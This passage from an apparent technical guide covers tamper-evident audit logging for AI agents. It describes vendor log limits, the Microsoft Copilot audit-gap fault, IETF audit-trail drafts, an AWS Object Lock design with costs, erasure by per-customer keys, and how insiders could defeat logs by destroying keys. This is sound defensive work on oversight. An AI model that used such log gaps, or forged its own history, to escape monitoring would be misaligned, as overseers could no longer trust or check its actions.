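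The protection ends when the customer downloads a file. The file has no signature, so an employee with access to the company's archive could change 4,800 to 480 in the downloaded copy and nothing in the file would reveal it. For the first 30 days, somebody could detect the change by comparing the copy with OpenAI's original. After that, the original is gone and the copy is only as reliable as the storage it is in, which makes the missing signature much more important.

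AWS's Agentic AI Lens, its guidance for agent builders, uses "immutable storage" to mean S3 Object Lock in compliance mode. The lock protects the log in the bucket, but it doesn't prove that a copy stored elsewhere matches the original. CloudTrail's digests provide that proof for CloudTrail's own files. AWS customers can protect the same events in three ways: the 90-day history that users can't edit, a trail that delivers to a locked bucket, and digests that an outsider can check.

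The lack of an editing interface does little to restrict the vendor, as a change by Anthropic shows. Since 24 September 2026, its Activity Feed has returned no file names or titles for entries about files, project documents and published artifacts, including entries from before that date. If a company downloaded an entry in August that named an uploaded file as "refund-policy.docx", and downloaded the same entry again in December, the second copy would lack the name and have a different hash.

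Anthropic documented the change and applied it to every customer, so there is no reason to suspect a cover-up. But an outsider comparing the two versions would see what looks like tampering, and only Anthropic's documentation would explain the difference. A customer that wants stable evidence should keep its first download, hash it and lock it.

Even an unaltered log entry can be misread. Anthropic warns that processes it runs on a user's behalf can currently appear under that user's name. A "viewed" entry for a chat means only that an app loaded the chat, possibly in the background. If Anthropic staff act on an account, the entry doesn't identify which staff member it was.

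### Downloading a complete copy

Since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a signature, the customer has to produce its own evidence that a download is complete and unaltered. Anthropic's lists don't include a total count or a checksum. Anthropic advises customers to note where each download started and ended, the number of records, the time and the identifier of the last request, and to store a hash of every record. These notes come from the customer, so they would persuade an outsider only if the customer had anchored them.

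A program that downloads log entries in hourly blocks can miss those that are indexed late. Suppose it runs at 15:01 and requests everything from 14:00 to 15:00. If an action from 14:59 takes three minutes to reach Anthropic's index, that run will miss it, and so will the next, which requests entries from 15:00 onward. Anthropic recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes and removing duplicates, or rechecking older periods from time to time.

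With OpenAI, the main danger is that the program that downloads the logs fails without anyone noticing. If it stopped for 35 days, the logs from the first five of those days would be lost. An alarm for when no file has arrived for a day would leave plenty of time to fix the fault.

AWS offers the most direct way to lock agent logs. AWS (2025) announced that AgentCore's Gateway, which connects agents to their tools, can save a log of each call in an S3 bucket. If the bucket has a default retention period in compliance mode, each file is locked as soon as it arrives, with no need for a download program that could fail. For Cowork and Claude Code, the nearest equivalent is a live feed that sends events in a common format, OpenTelemetry, to a server the customer runs. The feed arrives sooner than a downloaded transcript, but it includes only shortened tool inputs, and it omits some other content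 unless the customer turns on capture.

### The missing Copilot entries

The 2025 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how a gap in a platform's log can go unnoticed. Zack Korman found it by accident on 4 July while testing a Pistachio feature that depended on the log. Copilot had summarised a file, but the audit entry didn't include the file. An investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot at a certain time, but not which document it had read. Korman could reproduce the fault on request, so an employee could also have triggered it deliberately.

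Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already described the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Customers' logs may therefore have had gaps for a year or more before Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August 2025.

Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and didn't give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It told Korman that it issues these numbers when customers have to do something to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. That policy is reasonable for most software faults but poor for a faulty log, because the fix didn't restore the missing file names, and a company that had cleared an employee based on the log would have wanted to reopen the case.

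Tony Redmond's site Office 365 for IT Pros later tested the fix. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that repeating the request that had caused the gap produced an entry with the files Copilot had used. The AI Incident Database also covers the case in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. The OECD's entry on the case mentions no specific harm, but this is weak reassurance because an investigator would have needed the missing file names to discover any harm.

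A repaired log can also fail again. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, gives the details of Datadog's findings about Microsoft's tool for building agents. In late August and September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of change to an agent:

- changes to its login requirement, including removal;
- changes to its conversation logging, including switching it off;
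- sharing it with other users;
- publishing a new version.

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving the entries that Microsoft promised in its documentation.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that entries for the first two changes were again missing or appeared only sometimes. Microsoft developed another fix, but Knowles still saw inconsistent results in early 2026. On 2 March, Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. The two companies may have tested under different conditions, so it's hard to say how many customers this affected.

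Locking an exported copy would not have helped in either case, because the entries were missing or incomplete from the start. Both gaps were found by performing a known action, waiting, and looking for its entry. Datadog waited 24 hours so that late entries could arrive. A deployer can run the same test with a harmless file every week and whenever the vendor changes the product.

Logging of administrators' actions is also recent. Microsoft (2025) announced that between late October and mid-November 2025 it would start logging changes administrators make to Copilot agents. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that this logging still covered only Copilot Studio agents in February 2026. Microsoft also warns that all audit logging is off by default for small-business licences and some free trials. Customers have to pay extra to log the use of other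 companies' AI apps.

### How many deployers lock their logs?

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many deployers lock their agent logs. Many sources advise it, and every large cloud offers a way to do it.

The clearest recommendation comes from AWS, whose Agentic AI Lens tells agent builders to write compliance logs to S3 with Object Lock in compliance mode. It rates the risk of not having proper logs and audit trails as high. It suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Only the compliance logs are locked, which makes sense because few companies would want to pay to store years of debugging output that they can't delete.

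The same guidance tells builders to remove personal data before a log reaches storage. This avoids locking data that a customer may later ask the company to erase, but it can weaken the evidence. If the customer's name and account number were removed from the refund's entry, the accountants couldn't tell from the log who received the $4,800. The retailer could instead keep an order number in the log and the customer's details in a separate database that allows deletion.

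*Control 1.7* similarly warns brokers on Microsoft's platform that Purview Audit does not by itself meet the SEC's storage rule, even with ten-year retention. It advises them to export the records to a locked Azure container or a specialist archive, or to use the rule's audit-trail alternative.

Defaults are much weaker than the recommendations. None of the platforms in the table documents a customer-controlled lock that is on by default. CloudTrail's signed digests are on by default for trails created in the web console, but customers still have to create the trail. Microsoft says that centrally collected Azure logs are kept for 30 days by default, though customers can extend this to 12 years. Microsoft points out that, with the default setting, a company investigating a compromised agent after three months would find nothing.

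The available research doesn't show how many companies keep their agent logs in locked buckets. Dai and colleagues found no independently written log in sixteen agent frameworks, but they examined software, and a company can add a locked bucket to any of those frameworks. The AI Agent Index, which researchers compile largely from developers' disclosures, describes agent products but not how each customer stores its logs. AWS, Microsoft and Google could count the locked buckets, but they couldn't easily tell which ones hold agent logs.

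I can't reliably estimate how many deployers use write-once storage for agent logs, but it seems unlikely to be common outside regulated industries because it is optional, costs money and is useful only after a dispute. A useful survey would ask deployers for the lock mode and retain-until date of one recent agent log, since a company can enable Object Lock without locking anything.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

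Each of these platforms uses its own format, so a company with agents on three of them has three sets of fields to reconcile. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format with hash chaining built in. Every record has twelve required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N − 1)

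Before computing the hash, the software arranges the record's contents in a standard order so that two programs get the same hash. A session should end with a closing record that includes the number of records. If someone deleted the last few records, the closing record would be missing too, which would warn a reader.

The second version of the draft, from 19 August 2026, added a field for whether the software wrote a record before or after the action. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, every payment needs a record beforehand, with the decision to allow it, and another afterwards, with the result. The refund agent isn't high-risk, but the retailer could still benefit from keeping both records, because the first would survive if the harness crashed just after sending the 4,800 dollars. A harness that writes both records can still falsify both, so for agents with a verified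 identity the draft recommends a separate recording program with its own signing key. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records to protect privacy. A tool call appears as the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, so the record of the refund would not show the amount. The company has to keep the text in a separate system. This separation works well with a storage lock, because the retailer could lock the hashes for years and still erase a customer's text on request. The accountants could detect an edit because the text would no longer match the locked hash, but if somebody deleted the text, they would know only that a call had taken place.

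Guessing can recover a short input from such a hash, although Sharif writes that nobody can reverse one to recover the data. Somebody who knew the order number and the format could try every amount up to 10,000 dollars, to the cent. An ordinary computer could test those million possibilities in about a second.

The draft also describes how to erase a record without breaking the chain. The software replaces the record with a "tombstone" that states when and why it was deleted and keeps the original hash, and programs that check the chain accept the mismatch. Someone with permission to do this could remove the refund's record and cite a privacy request, and later readers would see that a record was deleted but not what it contained. Nobody could make this replacement in a file under a compliance-mode lock, so a company that uses both features has to keep personal data out of the locked file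 from the start.

Despite its formal language, the draft is one person's proposal. Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and the IETF lists the first version of Sharif's text as an individual draft with no working group. The current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless the author renews it. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them a few weeks before this version was published.

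*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a competing approach. In another competitor, AGTP-LOG, a draft on the IETF's website (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each record so that an agent can't forge its own history. That would stop a faulty or hijacked agent, but a platform operator that held the signing key could still rewrite the log.

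## How would a deployer put the pieces together, and at what cost?

A deployer that runs its own harness doesn't need to wait for a common log format. Suppose the retailer's refund agent makes 200,000 tool calls a day on AWS, including order lookups, policy checks and refunds, and each call's record takes 4 kilobytes. The agent then produces 0.8 gigabytes of records a day, 292 gigabytes a year and about 2 terabytes in seven years, which could fit on a laptop. Controlling who can reach the records and noticing when they stop arriving is harder than storing them.

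### Which records, and in whose account?

The retailer collects three records of each refund: the harness log (with AWS's request identifiers), CloudTrail's entry for the function call, and the payment firm's daily statement. It stores a copy of the statement with the logs. Every morning, a program refunds one dollar to the retailer's own card and looks for that refund in all three records. If the refund is missing from one, the retailer knows which record has failed.

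For CloudTrail, the retailer selects data events for every function in the agent's account. Selecting only the refund function would be slightly cheaper, but developers add tools and might forget to add them to the trail. If the selection is wrong, the harness log will contain calls that CloudTrail lacks, so a program compares the number of calls in the two logs each day, after allowing a day for late deliveries. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show trends such as error rates but can't replace the individual entry for 14:47.

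The deployer sends all the logs to a separate AWS account where no agent runs. AWS's *Cost-optimized log aggregation and archival in Amazon S3 using s3tar* describes a central log account as the typical arrangement. The harness passes each record to an uploader on another machine, and the uploader can only add files to the log account. To test the separation, the deployer uses the agent's credentials to try to list, read and delete a log. Each attempt should fail with an "access denied" error.

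The deployer stores the harness log and CloudTrail's files in separate buckets and puts nothing else in either. Barking Iguana's *How to Lock Down S3 for Seven-Year WORM Compliance* (2026) warns against adding working files that a program overwrites, because the old versions accumulate until their locks expire.

The choice of bucket matters because AWS doesn't let anyone turn off Object Lock or suspend versioning once a bucket has Object Lock. Such a bucket also can't receive S3's server access logs, a separate record of requests to a bucket. The retailer therefore turns on data events for the harness-log bucket too, so that CloudTrail records who reads, adds or tries to delete a log.

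### A trial before the final lock

The default retention will be 365 days in compliance mode, but the retailer starts with two weeks in governance mode, where an administrator can still undo a mistake. AWS's *Protecting data with Amazon S3 Object Lock* notes that the lock has no charge of its own, so a mistake adds only storage charges, though these can be large. If the uploader accidentally attached customers' photos and each record grew to 4 megabytes, a month of logs would take 24 terabytes. Keeping that month's logs under a seven-year compliance lock would cost about $46,000 in ordinary S3 storage.

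During the trial, the retailer checks four things:

- The uploader sends a checksum with each file. S3 requires one for uploads with a retention period, so an uploader without it gets errors while records accumulate on its disk.
- A person without the bypass permission can't delete a locked version.
- A few files with one-day locks disappear after the lock ends, as the retailer's clean-up rule intends.
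- A sample of records contains no personal data that the retailer meant to remove.

The retailer then changes the default to compliance mode. The new default doesn't cover the trial's files, so the retailer locks them again, in compliance mode too. Otherwise, an auditor could reasonably ask why two weeks of logs were in governance mode.

### Validation, alarms and a test restore

A program outside the agent's account validates CloudTrail's files every morning, covering the previous two days because some files arrive late. It sends the accountants the result, including the number of digests and the number of valid log files. If the report doesn't arrive, the accountants ask why, so that they don't mistake a broken checker for a clean result.

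The retailer has to check the harness log separately. Each month, it has S3 compute checksums for the stored files in bulk and compares them with the hashes it anchored outside AWS when it uploaded the files. Because S3 computes the checksums, this mainly finds damaged files and mistakes by the retailer. To check AWS as well, the retailer downloads a few files and hashes them on its own computer.

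Three alarms go to a person outside the team that runs the agent. The first goes off when somebody stops, deletes or changes the trail. The second goes off when no harness log has arrived for five minutes. The agent averages 139 calls a minute, so a gap that long is suspicious during the day. At night, the uploader sends an empty file every minute to show that it is still running. The third goes off when S3 publishes a notification that somebody has explicitly changed a file's retention settings. During the trial, the retailer stops the trail and the uploader on purpose and measures how long each alarm takes to go off.

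Every three months, an accountant picks a refund from an old log and tries to reconstruct it. The accountant has to find the file, decrypt it, check its hash against the anchor, and read the amount, the customer's complaint and the approval. This test reveals problems that the other tests miss, such as a permission that only a former employee had or a file format that only a discontinued program can read.

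### The yearly bill

These are list prices for AWS's US East region. Ordinary S3 storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte a month, according to CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending. Uploads cost $0.005 per 1,000, according to Toor of the storage company Cloudian. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events and nothing for the first copy of management events. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a checksum job at $0.25, plus $1 per million files and $0.004 per gigabyte.

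The calculation assumes that each tool call runs one function and that the uploader sends one file a minute. The last line covers encryption keys for customers' personal data, assuming 20,000 conversations a day and one key request per conversation.

| Item | Yearly cost with one year of logs | Yearly cost with seven years of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the harness log | $81 | $564 |
| Uploads and their data events | $3 | $3 |
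| Data events for the agent's functions | $73 | $73 |
| Monthly checksum jobs | $23 | $145 |
| Encryption keys for personal data | $33 | $33 |
| Total | About $210 | About $820 |

CloudTrail's own compressed files would add a few dollars for each year of logs. The storage figures are slightly too high because AWS bills in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones. Keeping a copy at a second cloud would roughly double the storage cost. Sending it there should be free, because AWS doesn't charge for the first 100 gigabytes transferred out each month, and these logs would use only 24.

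The disputed $4,800 would pay for almost six years of the more expensive version. Staff time costs more than the technology. If an engineer spent three hours a month on the checks and test restores, at $80 an hour, that would come to $2,880 a year.

A second CloudTrail trail could still raise the bill sharply. AWS charges $2.00 per 100,000 management events for every copy after the first, which is 20 times the price of data events. Companies often create a second copy by accident, when both the company and one of its accounts have a trail. Calls to models on Amazon Bedrock count as management events. If the refund agent makes one model call for each tool call, a second trail would cost $1,460 a year. That would double if the model streams its replies, because CloudTrail then records two events per call.

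### One file per call, or batches?

The uploader could lock each record immediately by sending it as a separate file. Collecting records and sending them together is much cheaper but leaves them unlocked for longer.

| Upload | Files a year | Uploads and their data events, per year | Monthly checksum jobs, per year | Longest wait for the lock | Average records in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
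| Every call | 73,000,000 | $438 | $893 | About a second | 1 |
| Every minute | 525,600 | $3.15 | $23 | 1 minute | 139 |
| Every 5 minutes | 105,120 | $0.63 | $18 | 5 minutes | 694 |
| Every hour | 8,760 | $0.05 | $17 | 1 hour | 8,333 |

Uploading one file a minute instead of one per call saves about $1,300 a year. Uploading one an hour would save less than $10 more, but someone with access to the uploader's disk could then change up to an hour of records, and a crash could destroy them. One file a minute is therefore the sensible choice here. The agent can't reach the records waiting on the uploader's machine, so the people who could change them in that minute are the uploader's administrators.

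The retailer could make an exception for large refunds by uploading the record of any refund above $1,000 immediately and having the harness wait for S3's confirmation before it calls the payment firm. With 500 such refunds a day, the extra uploads would cost about a dollar a year. However, large refunds would stop whenever S3 or the uploader was unavailable. An hour-long stoppage would probably be tolerable for a retailer, though not for a stock exchange.

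Small files also rule out the cheapest storage. S3 Glacier Deep Archive costs about $0.001 per gigabyte a month, and locks stay in force when files move there. But AWS adds 40 kilobytes of billable metadata to every archived file and charges 8 of them at the ordinary rate. A 4-kilobyte record therefore costs more than twice as much to keep in Deep Archive as in ordinary storage. (An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, says that archiving pays for files above 3.1 kilobytes, but the 8 kilobytes at the ordinary rate already cost more than that.)

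Moving the files costs even more. At the answer's price of $0.06 per 1,000 files, archiving a year of single-call records would cost $4,380, while keeping them in ordinary storage for seven years would cost about $560. AWS's *Transitioning objects using Amazon S3 Lifecycle* states that S3 stopped moving files smaller than 128 kilobytes by default in September 2024. A one-minute batch with at least 32 calls is large enough to move.

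With one-minute batches, archiving after 90 days would cut the storage bill for seven years of logs from $564 to about $85 a year, but anyone who wants an old log would have to request a temporary copy and wait for hours. The refund agent's logs are small enough that the retailer might well not bother, though a company with more data would. Barking Iguana gives the example of a financial platform that writes 50 gigabytes of transactions a day and accumulates about 130 terabytes. Storing that much data would cost about $3,000 a month in ordinary storage or $130 in Deep Archive.

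A company has to combine its records before it locks them. In *Cost-optimized log aggregation and archival*, AWS describes a tool that bundles small files already in S3. For 10 million files a day, it cuts the cost of moving them to an archive from $200 to $8 a day. The design suits debugging logs, but it would weaken locked evidence because it puts the bundles in a bucket without versioning, where Object Lock can't work, and then deletes the originals. In a compliance-mode bucket the originals would stay, so the company would pay to store both copies, and only the originals would be locked.

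### Erasing a customer from a locked log

The customer who received the $4,800 may later ask the retailer to erase her data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people this right, and a company normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for a legal claim. That exception would probably cover a refund in dispute, but it is harder to apply to millions of ordinary order lookups that the retailer keeps in case somebody complains. Under a compliance lock, the retailer couldn't erase either kind of record.

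European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in blockchains, where nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the board of the EU's data protection authorities, strongly discourage storing personal data on a blockchain as plain text. heise online's *Right to erasure* reports that, under the 2025 draft, companies must be able to make the stored data effectively anonymous when somebody asks for deletion. The guidelines don't discuss cloud storage locks, which, unlike blockchain records, end on a known date. Still, a retailer that locks plain-text complaints for seven years would struggle to explain why the same reasoning shouldn't apply.

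#### Redaction before writing

As AWS advises, the retailer could use a filter in Amazon Bedrock to detect and remove personal data before a record reaches the bucket.

A filter works well on fields with a fixed format and less well on a customer's own words. If it missed one record in a thousand, the retailer would lock 200 records containing personal data every day. If it removed too much, the accountants could lose part of the customer's complaint, which may be the only explanation for the amount.

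The retailer can keep some of the connection by replacing the customer's account number with a keyed hash, a technique the EDPB describes. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as the input. The accountants could use the key to compute one customer's hash and find all her refunds. An outsider without the key couldn't recover the account number by trying every possibility, which is possible with an ordinary hash. The hash is still personal data as long as the retailer has the key. An order number is also personal data if it leads to a customer in another database.

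#### A short lock

Alternatively, the retailer could lock everything for 30 days and then delete it, which would satisfy most erasure requests within the legal deadline. If a dispute began during that time, someone could extend the lock on the relevant files. This would have worked for the $4,800 refund, but it fails if a dispute begins after the files are deleted. An employee who shared in the money would only have to avoid attention for a month before routine deletion removed the evidence.

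#### A key for each customer

Encryption lets the retailer lock its log files for longer. When a customer first contacts the agent, the retailer creates an encryption key for her. The harness encrypts her name, account number and messages with that key, and leaves the amount, time, order number and approval readable. The retailer stores the key in an ordinary database outside the locked bucket. If she asks for erasure, it deletes her key. The locked file doesn't change and still matches its hash, but nobody can read her name, account number or messages, even in copies at a second cloud.

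*aiAuthZ* uses a related method, which it calls crypto-erasure, that clears a row's encrypted content but keeps the row, so the hash chain remains intact. Nobody can clear anything in a file under a compliance lock, so the only way to make the content unreadable there is to delete the key.

The cost depends on the kind of key. AWS charges $1 a month for each key in its Key Management Service (KMS), so one key for each of 100,000 customers would cost $1.2 million a year. But KMS can generate data keys, which have no monthly charge. The retailer would pay about 30 cents to generate 100,000 of them, and $1 a month for a master key that encrypts the data keys in its database.

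It isn't settled whether destroying a key counts as erasure. Encrypted data remains personal data under the GDPR, according to the National Law Review's summary of the draft guidelines. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final version for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the board has since opened a consultation on separate anonymisation guidelines. The argument that destroying a key counts as erasure is strong if no copy of the key survives. Copies usually survive in database backups, so the retailer should delete those after a few weeks.

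For the refund agent, it works best to combine a one-year lock, a filter that removes fields nobody will need, and a separate encryption key for each customer's name and complaint. If a customer asks for erasure while her refund is in dispute, the retailer would keep her key until the dispute ends and tell her why.

### When an insider destroys the key

The same method lets an insider defeat a lock without deleting any logs. AWS warns that Object Lock doesn't protect against the loss of encryption keys. Suppose the retailer had encrypted the whole log bucket with one KMS key of its own, and the employee who set the refund limit too high could manage that key. The employee could make a year of locked logs unreadable by destroying the key, and the logs' locks, dates and hashes would still pass inspection.

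According to AWS's guide *Delete an AWS KMS key*, a person deleting a KMS key has to schedule the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, and the default is 30. The key stops working during the wait, but someone with permission can cancel the deletion. CloudTrail records both the scheduling and the deletion. If the employee had chosen seven days on 2 December, the accountants would have found the logs unreadable on 8 December and had about a day left to cancel the deletion. With the default, they would have had until 1 January.

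The best protection is to avoid depending on a key that an employee can delete. By default, S3 encrypts new files with keys that AWS manages and customers can't delete. If the retailer uses those keys for the bucket and its own keys only for personal data, an insider can destroy the customer's complaint by deleting a key, but not the amount, the time or the approval.

The master key and the database of customer keys still need protection:

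- Only two or three people can schedule the deletion of the master key, and none of them runs the agent or administers the logs. Prowler recommends this separation, together with approval for changes.
- The permissions refuse any waiting period shorter than 30 days.
- The master key is in the log account. If it were in the agent's account, closing that account would make the customer keys useless while the logs survived.
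- Deleting a customer's key takes two people and a 14-day delay, which still fits within the GDPR's month. The database has no waiting period of its own, so the retailer has to build one.
- Nobody can delete the key of a customer whose refund is in dispute. Otherwise, a fake erasure request would be a convenient way to hide a fraud.

An alarm that goes off when somebody schedules a key for deletion is essential. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes a different alarm, which goes off when somebody tries to use such a key. If the current master key were scheduled for deletion, that alarm would go off within minutes, because every new conversation needs the key. But if the retailer started a new master key each year, last year's would be used only to read old logs, and it could be deleted before the alarm went off. The alarm email also doesn't identify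 the key, so the recipient has to look it up in CloudTrail.

A backup of the key may not help either. A company that imports its own key material into KMS can keep a copy and import it again if somebody deletes only the material. But if somebody deletes a whole symmetric KMS key, the usual type, a new key made from the same material can't decrypt the old data.

An insider who controls the uploader could also encrypt new logs with a key that only the insider has. S3 lets customers supply their own encryption key with each request, but AWS announced that this option would be off by default on new buckets from 6 April 2026. The retailer should leave it off. If someone encrypted a file before uploading it, the test restore would reveal the problem, though possibly not for three months.

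### Checks for an auditor

An auditor can judge most of this set-up in a day, using one refund of the auditor's own choice:

1. Find the refund's log and read the lock on that version. It should be in compliance mode, with an end date a full year after the upload.
2. Ask someone to try to read and delete the log with the agent's credentials. Both attempts should fail.
3. Pick ten payments from the payment firm's statement and look for each one in the harness log and in CloudTrail.
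4. Validate CloudTrail's files for that day with public keys obtained directly from AWS. There should be 24 hourly digests for each Region.
5. Hash the log on another computer and compare the result with the anchor outside AWS.
6. Have someone stop the uploader for ten minutes, and note who receives the alarm and when.
7. List everyone who can change the trail, delete a key or close the log account. Nobody who runs the agent should be on the list.
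8. Pick a past erasure request. Two people should have approved it, and nobody should still be able to read the customer's messages.
9. Ask for the oldest log still under a lock, and time how long it takes until somebody can read the refund in it.
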